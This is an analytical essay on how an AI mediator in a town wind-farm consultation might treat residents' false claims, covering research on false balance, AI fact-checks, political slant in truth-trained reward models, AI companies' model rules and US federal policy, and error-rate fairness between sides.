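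Benchmarks such as Polistemics give the model its sources. This is the right way to test whether a model reports a passage faithfully, but it can't show which passages the model would find itself. The paired-prompt audits that AI companies run can't show the effect of memory, because the prompts are sent without a user's history. An auditor can test both by connecting the model to the web and using accounts with real histories, but the results then change from week to week. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that timing, location and type of subscription can alter the results of its earlier audits of false claims.

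The raters also differ. Paid participants may guess what a study is looking for and answer accordingly. Volunteers on X have no researcher to please, but they choose what to rate. Laprevotte cites research showing that they disproportionately flag and rate posts they disagree with. This affects AI writers directly, because flags help determine which posts reach them. If one side flags more, its opponents will receive more notes, even if every note is fair. Laprevotte also cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes.

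A council that lets residents rate a draft online faces the same risk on a smaller scale, since ten determined opponents, or ten of the developer's employees, could shift the result. It can measure the distortion by asking a random sample of residents to rate the same draft. If volunteers on one side give it 0.40 and sampled residents on that side give it 0.65, the volunteers are probably the angriest part of that side, and the council should publish both figures.

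## When one side's claim is false

Residents' ratings of a draft can't establish whether turbine noise causes cancer. A mediator has to distinguish that claim from a complaint that turbines spoil the view, and treat the two differently.

### Values, mixed evidence and settled facts

A mediator can sort disputes by what evidence could settle them. No measurement would settle a dispute about values, such as whether the ridge matters more than the income from the turbines, so the mediator should report the positions without choosing between them.

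Evidence could settle the argument about house prices, but so far it is mixed. Guo, Wenz and Auffhammer (2024), in *The visual effect of wind turbines on property values is small and diminishing in space and time*, estimated that a visible turbine within 10 kilometres lowers an American home's value by about 1% on average. Brunner, Hoen and colleagues (2024), in *Commercial wind turbines and residential home values*, found a fall of about 11% within a mile of a newly announced project. However, prices recovered within about five years of the turbines starting up, and the fall appeared only in counties with more than 250,000 people. A supporter and an opponent could each quote one of these figures accurately, so the mediator should give both and say which homes they describe.

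The American Cancer Society said in 2019 that it knew of no credible evidence linking wind turbine noise to cancer. However, the Council of Canadian Academies (2015), in *Understanding the Evidence*, concluded that the noise can cause annoyance and found limited evidence that it disturbs sleep. A mediator that dismissed every complaint about noise because of the cancer claim would be making a factual error of its own.

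Many comments raise more than one kind of dispute. For example, "The turbines should stand two kilometres from any home because the noise causes cancer" combines a false claim with a demand that people could also make for other reasons, such as annoyance at the noise. The mediator should therefore classify each part of a comment separately.

### Who does the sorting

The mediator helps one side if it mistakes a factual claim for a value judgment, or the reverse. If it treats the cancer claim as a matter of opinion, it makes the claim seem more credible than the evidence supports. If it treats "the town should build the wind farm" as settled because most energy experts like wind power, it overrules residents on a question of values.

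The defaults AI companies have set leave a lot open. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, tells Claude to try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". That phrase doesn't settle whose consensus counts. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for a company to stay out of disputes about values, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular dispute is about values.

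Existing deliberations usually give part of this job to people. As Tessler and colleagues note, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly hears from a range of experts, and deliberative polls give participants balanced briefing materials. The town could do this on a small scale. The model would propose a category for each factual claim and list its sources. A panel with members nominated by both sides, plus someone who knows the research, would confirm or change the category before the model drafts anything.

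A panel member who objects to a claim should have to produce evidence that the rest of the panel can examine. If one member's objection were enough to move a claim from "settled" to "mixed", either side could turn any inconvenient fact into an open question. The council shouldn't make the final decision alone, since it may want the wind farm.

### What balanced coverage does to beliefs

Journalists have argued about false balance for much longer than AI developers have. The Online News Association's *Balance and fairness* tells reporters to ask whether an opposing view provides only "false balance". Duck of Minerva's *Can the news ever be impartial?* argues that the BBC created false balance during the Brexit campaign by implying that both sides had sound economic reasons, although very few economists thought so. But a voter could accept the economists' view and still want to leave the EU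 for other reasons, so correcting the economics wouldn't have settled which way to vote.

Experiments suggest that false balance changes what people believe. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read different articles about whether vaccines cause autism, which research has shown they don't. People who read an article presenting both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, apparently because they were more likely to think that experts were divided.

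Telling readers how many experts are on each side may not be enough. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed people how a panel of economists had voted on various claims. Those who also saw one comment from each side were worse at telling near-unanimous questions from divided ones, even though they could see the vote counts. A wind-farm draft that reported a medical consensus and then quoted one resident on each side could have the same effect.

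Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *When fairness is flawed*, found a similar problem with balanced reports on climate change, and found that stating where the weight of the evidence lay reduced it. This supports putting a clear sentence about the evidence, instead of an opposing quotation, next to a false claim. All three studies used texts written like news reports or expert commentary, so the size of the effect in an AI-written summary is unknown.

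### What corrections do to belief and trust

In the best-known experiment on AI corrections, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group chatted with it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale.

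A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 to be true, one misleading and none false. With a sample of that size, the rate of false claims could still be as high as about 2%, but the result is impressive for a model from 2023.

Two later studies help explain the result. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some participants they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked about equally well. So the evidence seems to matter more than any special trust in machines.

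A mediator usually can't talk with each participant about their own reasons, as GPT-4 did. A resident who reads a town summary gets a sentence or two. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could talk to participants one at a time before a group meets, partly to counter misinformation. They also warn that any one-to-one interaction that builds rapport brings a risk of manipulation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A council should therefore judge a mediator's corrections by their accuracy rather than by how many minds they change.

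Short corrections have a weaker record. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, gave Americans ChatGPT's verdicts on true and false political headlines. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't make people significantly better at telling true from false overall, whereas fact-checks written by people did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. The model was much weaker than today's, so its error rate is out of date, but people may still react to errors and hedging in the same way.

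Trust also depends on who makes the correction. In *@Grok is this true?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that AI fact-checks changed people's beliefs roughly as much as professional ones do. However, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity, which has a less political reputation. In *Whose Pants Are on Fire?*, Stein and Meyersohn (2024) found that readers also distrusted human journalists who corrected a claim more than those who confirmed one.

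People can accept a correction without changing sides. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) found that corrections of Donald Trump's false claims made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but barely affected their feelings about him. An opponent of the wind farm might likewise stop believing the claim about cancer and still oppose the turbines, which should make a correction easier for her side to accept.

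### Four responses to the cancer claim

The mediator can report a false claim as some residents' view, report it alongside the evidence, correct it in its own voice, or leave it out.

| Response | What the draft says | Honest? | Fair to the speaker? | Likely trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | "Some residents say that turbine noise causes cancer." | Literally true, but suggests an open question | Yes | Good among believers, poor among residents who know the evidence |
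| Report with evidence | "Some residents fear that turbine noise causes cancer. Research has found no such link, although the noise does annoy some neighbours." | Yes | Yes, if the wording is respectful | Probably best across both groups |
| Correct | "Turbine noise does not cause cancer." | Yes about cancer, but hides who raised it | Only partly | Depends on who seems to be making the correction |
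| Leave out | Nothing | Suggests that nobody raised the subject | No | Poor among the people who raised it |

The first response passes every test of faithfulness and is the easiest to defend as neutral. But readers may take the claim as a real possibility, and when the claim is about health, that belief can itself do harm. In *Can Expectations Produce Symptoms From Infrasound Associated With Wind Turbines?* (2014), Crichton, Dodd and colleagues exposed 54 people to ten minutes of infrasound (sound too low to hear) and ten minutes of silence that they believed was infrasound. People who had first watched material about the dangers of turbines reported more symptoms in both periods. The experiment was small and concerned symptoms like headaches, not cancer, but it suggests that an unchallenged claim about turbine noise could make some neighbours feel ill.

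People sometimes defend leaving the false claim out by arguing that repeating a falsehood spreads it. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) tested this in *Reminders and repetition of misinformation* and found that corrections worked better when they restated the false claim. Leaving the claim out also leaves the frightened residents without an answer. Omission makes more sense for a false accusation against a named neighbour, because publishing it could hurt someone even with a correction attached.

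The second of the four drafts is the best default for a consultation summary. It keeps the residents' concern on the record and prevents readers from mistaking it for a finding. It is also the only draft that mentions annoyance, the part of the complaint that research supports. The evidence has to be clear, though, because "Some experts disagree" would be another form of false balance.

A context note should open with the correction, while an explanation of a party's position should give the position first and the evidence after it. A group statement shouldn't assert the claim, although the Habermas Machine could include it because the system doesn't measure whether claims are true. The mediator could keep the demand for distance in the statement and record the claim, with the evidence, in an annex.

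### Why fair corrections can be unequal

Suppose each side makes ten checkable claims. Four of the opponents' claims are false, and one of the supporters' is. An accurate mediator will correct the opponents four times and the supporters once. Opponents who see only those totals may reasonably suspect bias.

The council could ask for equal numbers of corrections, k on each side, where k is between 1 and 4. To achieve this the mediator must ignore 4 − k of the opponents' false claims and wrongly "correct" k − 1 of the supporters' true ones:

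errors = (4 − k) + (k − 1) = 3

Every choice of k produces three errors. If k is 1, the mediator leaves three false statements uncorrected, and if k is 4, it declares three true statements false. If k is 2 or 3, it makes some errors of each kind.

A better test compares error rates instead of correction totals. The miss rate is the share of a side's false claims that the mediator fails to correct, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the side's true claims that it wrongly corrects. The accurate mediator has rates of zero for both sides. The mediator that corrects each side once misses 75% of the opponents' false claims and none of the supporters', so the test reveals the uneven treatment even though the totals are equal.

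Real mediators make errors, and the totals should still differ. Suppose that each side makes N claims, F of which are false, and that the miss rate m and false-alarm rate a are the same for both sides. The expected number of corrections for one side is

F × (1 − m) + (N − F) × a

so the expected gap between the sides is

(difference in false claims) × (1 − m − a)

An even-handed mediator with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5% can be expected to correct the opponents about 2.6 more times than the supporters.

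Equal error rates, however, make corrections less reliable for the side with fewer false claims. With the same figures, the mediator makes on average 3.6 right and 0.3 wrong corrections of the opponents, so about 92% are justified. It makes 0.9 right and 0.45 wrong corrections of the supporters, so only about 67% are justified. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this kind of conflict between equal error rates and equal reliability is unavoidable when two groups differ, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

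Wrong corrections cause the problem, so the practical remedy is to reduce false alarms. If a person reviews each correction and the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, the shares of corrections that are justified become about 98% and 91%. Most towns will have few enough false claims that reviewing every correction isn't a burden.

Equal rates also require an equal standard of evidence. If the mediator accepts a developer's brochure as proof of the expected income but demands peer-reviewed research from opponents, it will make different errors on each side. It must also choose which claims to check in the same way for both sides. If it checks all the opponents' claims but only half of the supporters', it can judge each one correctly and still miss half of the supporters' falsehoods. The council should therefore have it check every factual claim, or a random sample from each side.

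Ten claims are too few to measure any of this. With one false claim, the supporters' miss rate can only be 0% or 100%. An auditor could instead run test consultations that include 100 known false claims for each side. If the mediator misses about 10% of them, the margin of error for the difference between the sides is about 8 percentage points, so the audit would detect only a large bias.

A problem like the town's has already occurred on social media. For *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users. Those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups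 of ordinary people judged the quality. A neutral rule against such links would have produced unequal suspensions, although this doesn't prove that Twitter applied one.

Community Notes shows a similar gap without professional fact-checkers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, found that 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones received notes that people with different views rated helpful. Requiring agreement across views makes rater bias a less likely explanation. But volunteers choose which posts to write about, so the figure isn't a direct measure of how often each party is wrong.

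### Truth-trained models that leaned left

A model could also fail the test because of its training. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) examined reward models, which score answers so that developers can train another model to produce high-scoring ones. They used collections of scientific and everyday facts to train reward models to score true statements higher than false ones. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic.

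The truth-trained models tended to score left-leaning statements higher, and the effect was stronger in larger models. It was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. The researchers looked for political content and telltale wording in the training facts, but these didn't explain the result.

The left-leaning statements may have been true more often. This could account for some of the lean on climate, where many disputes involve facts, but not for a preference on questions of value, where neither statement is true or false. The models may instead have learned to associate factual writing with left-leaning opinions during pretraining. The pairs also might not have been equally well argued, since GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements. For a debate about a wind farm, the safest conclusion is that training a model to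 be truthful doesn't make it neutral about energy.

These were small models by current standards, and developers have since worked on political slant directly. Phan and colleagues trained a model to move its wording towards the midpoint, and Anthropic's latest models pass its own paired-prompt audit almost every time. But in PARETO, which covered only value disputes, the default answers of four of the five models got higher approval from liberals. Developers can therefore reduce the lean that Fulay and colleagues found, but a council can't assume that it has gone.

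Reducing political slant could also make a model less accurate. If training rewards a model for sounding equally favourable to both sides, it might learn to treat a settled fact as an open question. The main scores that Phan and colleagues reported would not show this. Developers should test whether the same model is slanted on disputed values and whether it states settled facts plainly, and publish the two results together.

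### What the companies' rules put first

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should by default be factually accurate and use neutral terms on politically sensitive topics. The request for several perspectives applies only where consensus is lacking, so it gives Claude no reason to balance the cancer claim with its opposite. Anthropic also asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which rules out a vague answer meant to avoid offending opponents of the turbines.

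Anthropic lets operators turn off the default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for instance to help people practise debating. That use makes sense, but a developer who commissioned its own "mediator" for the wind farm could also turn the default off. Residents should be able to see whether the operator has done so.

OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, have moved further towards correcting false claims. The first version, from May 2024, included an example in which a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model was to mention the scientific consensus once. If the user repeated the claim, the ideal reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and the model wasn't there to persuade anyone. This avoids nagging a single person, but in a public summary it would leave the repeated claim uncorrected.

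In a later version, OpenAI told the model to focus on "factual accuracy and reliability" and fairly represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. The reliable-sources standard resembles Wikipedia's rule of proportional weight, and it gives the cancer claim little space. OpenAI said the aim was to balance avoiding an agenda with giving critical feedback when appropriate.

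The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and agency as helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves. These two values mostly require the same thing of a mediator, since a resident can't choose well based on a false belief about cancer.

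But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values are also "frequently in conflict". He adds that users can still explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles. In the 2025 version, these included the objective point of view and the rule against lying. A council that builds on an OpenAI model should therefore put its own rule about false claims in the system prompt, where a resident's instruction can't override it.

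None of these documents guarantees how a model behaves. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always match its ideals. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with other models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79% of the time on average. It did worse on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. A model that presents varied opinions well can therefore still need to be checked for manipulation.

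### US federal rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for the models the US government buys. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires models to be nonpartisan, and requires developers not to build in partisan judgments on purpose unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

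On paper, these principles fit the three kinds of dispute quite well. Truth-seeking covers settled facts and mixed evidence, and neutrality covers values. But the order doesn't specify who decides which principle applies to a given dispute. Roytburg (2025) notes in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that the order names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. So the only ideology it singles out is one associated with the president's opponents, which weakens its claim to neutrality.

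In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, telling agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models and ask suppliers for documents such as a description of the model and an acceptable use policy. Users must also have a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

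Both documents are executive policy, not laws passed by Congress, so a later president could withdraw them. They apply only to federal purchases, so a town council doesn't have to follow them, although it may still buy a model that its developer has adjusted to meet them.

### When the checker is wrong

All of this assumes that someone can tell which claims are false, and both fact-checkers and models make mistakes. Random mistakes would affect both sides about equally, but mistakes that mostly favored one side would make the mediator partisan while it still had official authority. The lean that Fulay and colleagues found makes this a realistic worry.

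Studies of professional fact-checkers suggest that the risk is greatest with statements that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared two American fact-checking organisations and found that they rarely chose the same statements. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and clear truths but poorly on statements in between. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had examined and found only one real conflict after allowing for small differences in their rating scales. Checkers tend to agree on statements like the cancer claim but not on ones like the forecast for house prices, which is a reason to keep the "settled" category small.

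Citing evidence lets residents check a correction for themselves. The draft should link to the passage that supports the correction, since a link to a whole report is little use to someone with ten minutes to spare. A model can still be biased if it quotes real studies selectively, but citations let anyone who suspects this check whether it left out a better study.

The mediator should also state how confident it is, and preferably explain briefly what its confidence terms mean. If it labels claims "very likely false", an auditor can count, for each side, how many later prove false. If the mediator is right 95% of the time about one side and 75% about the other, it is miscalibrated and its errors favor one of them. The mediator should hedge when the evidence is uncertain, but never just to make a firm correction sound more polite, because in the headline experiment by DeVerna and colleagues,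 an "unsure" verdict made people believe false headlines more.

Appeals let the people affected challenge an error. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* objects that Anthropic's document provides no safeguards for users and no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims. A council can supply both for its own consultation. A resident whose claim the mediator has corrected should see the correction before publication and be able to submit evidence against it to somebody who didn't approve it. The council should publish how many appeals each side makes and how many succeed. These figures are only a rough guide to bias, because an organised group will appeal more often than a few unconnected residents.

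The remaining reply is to have people from both sides review the corrections, since ordinary people who disagree politically can often agree about facts. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues had 1,128 Americans rate 207 news articles from their headlines and opening sentences. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups matched professional fact-checkers' ratings about as closely as the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another. On X, people on both sides have rated AI-written notes at least as highly as human-written ones.

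Opponents won't always agree to a correction, so a review that requires their agreement has its own bias. If most of them believe the cancer claim, the rule will block its correction while letting through corrections of less popular errors. The miss rate would then be highest for whichever side holds its false beliefs most firmly. Tessler and colleagues describe the opposite danger, in which a process meant to improve the quality of a debate ends up "cooking the books" by silencing a minority.

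The council can limit both risks by giving reviewers a say over the evidence and wording without giving either side a veto. If the reviewers can't agree, the draft should still describe what the research has found and explain why some reviewers dispute it. A resident who thinks the reviewers are wrong can then read the objection beside the evidence.
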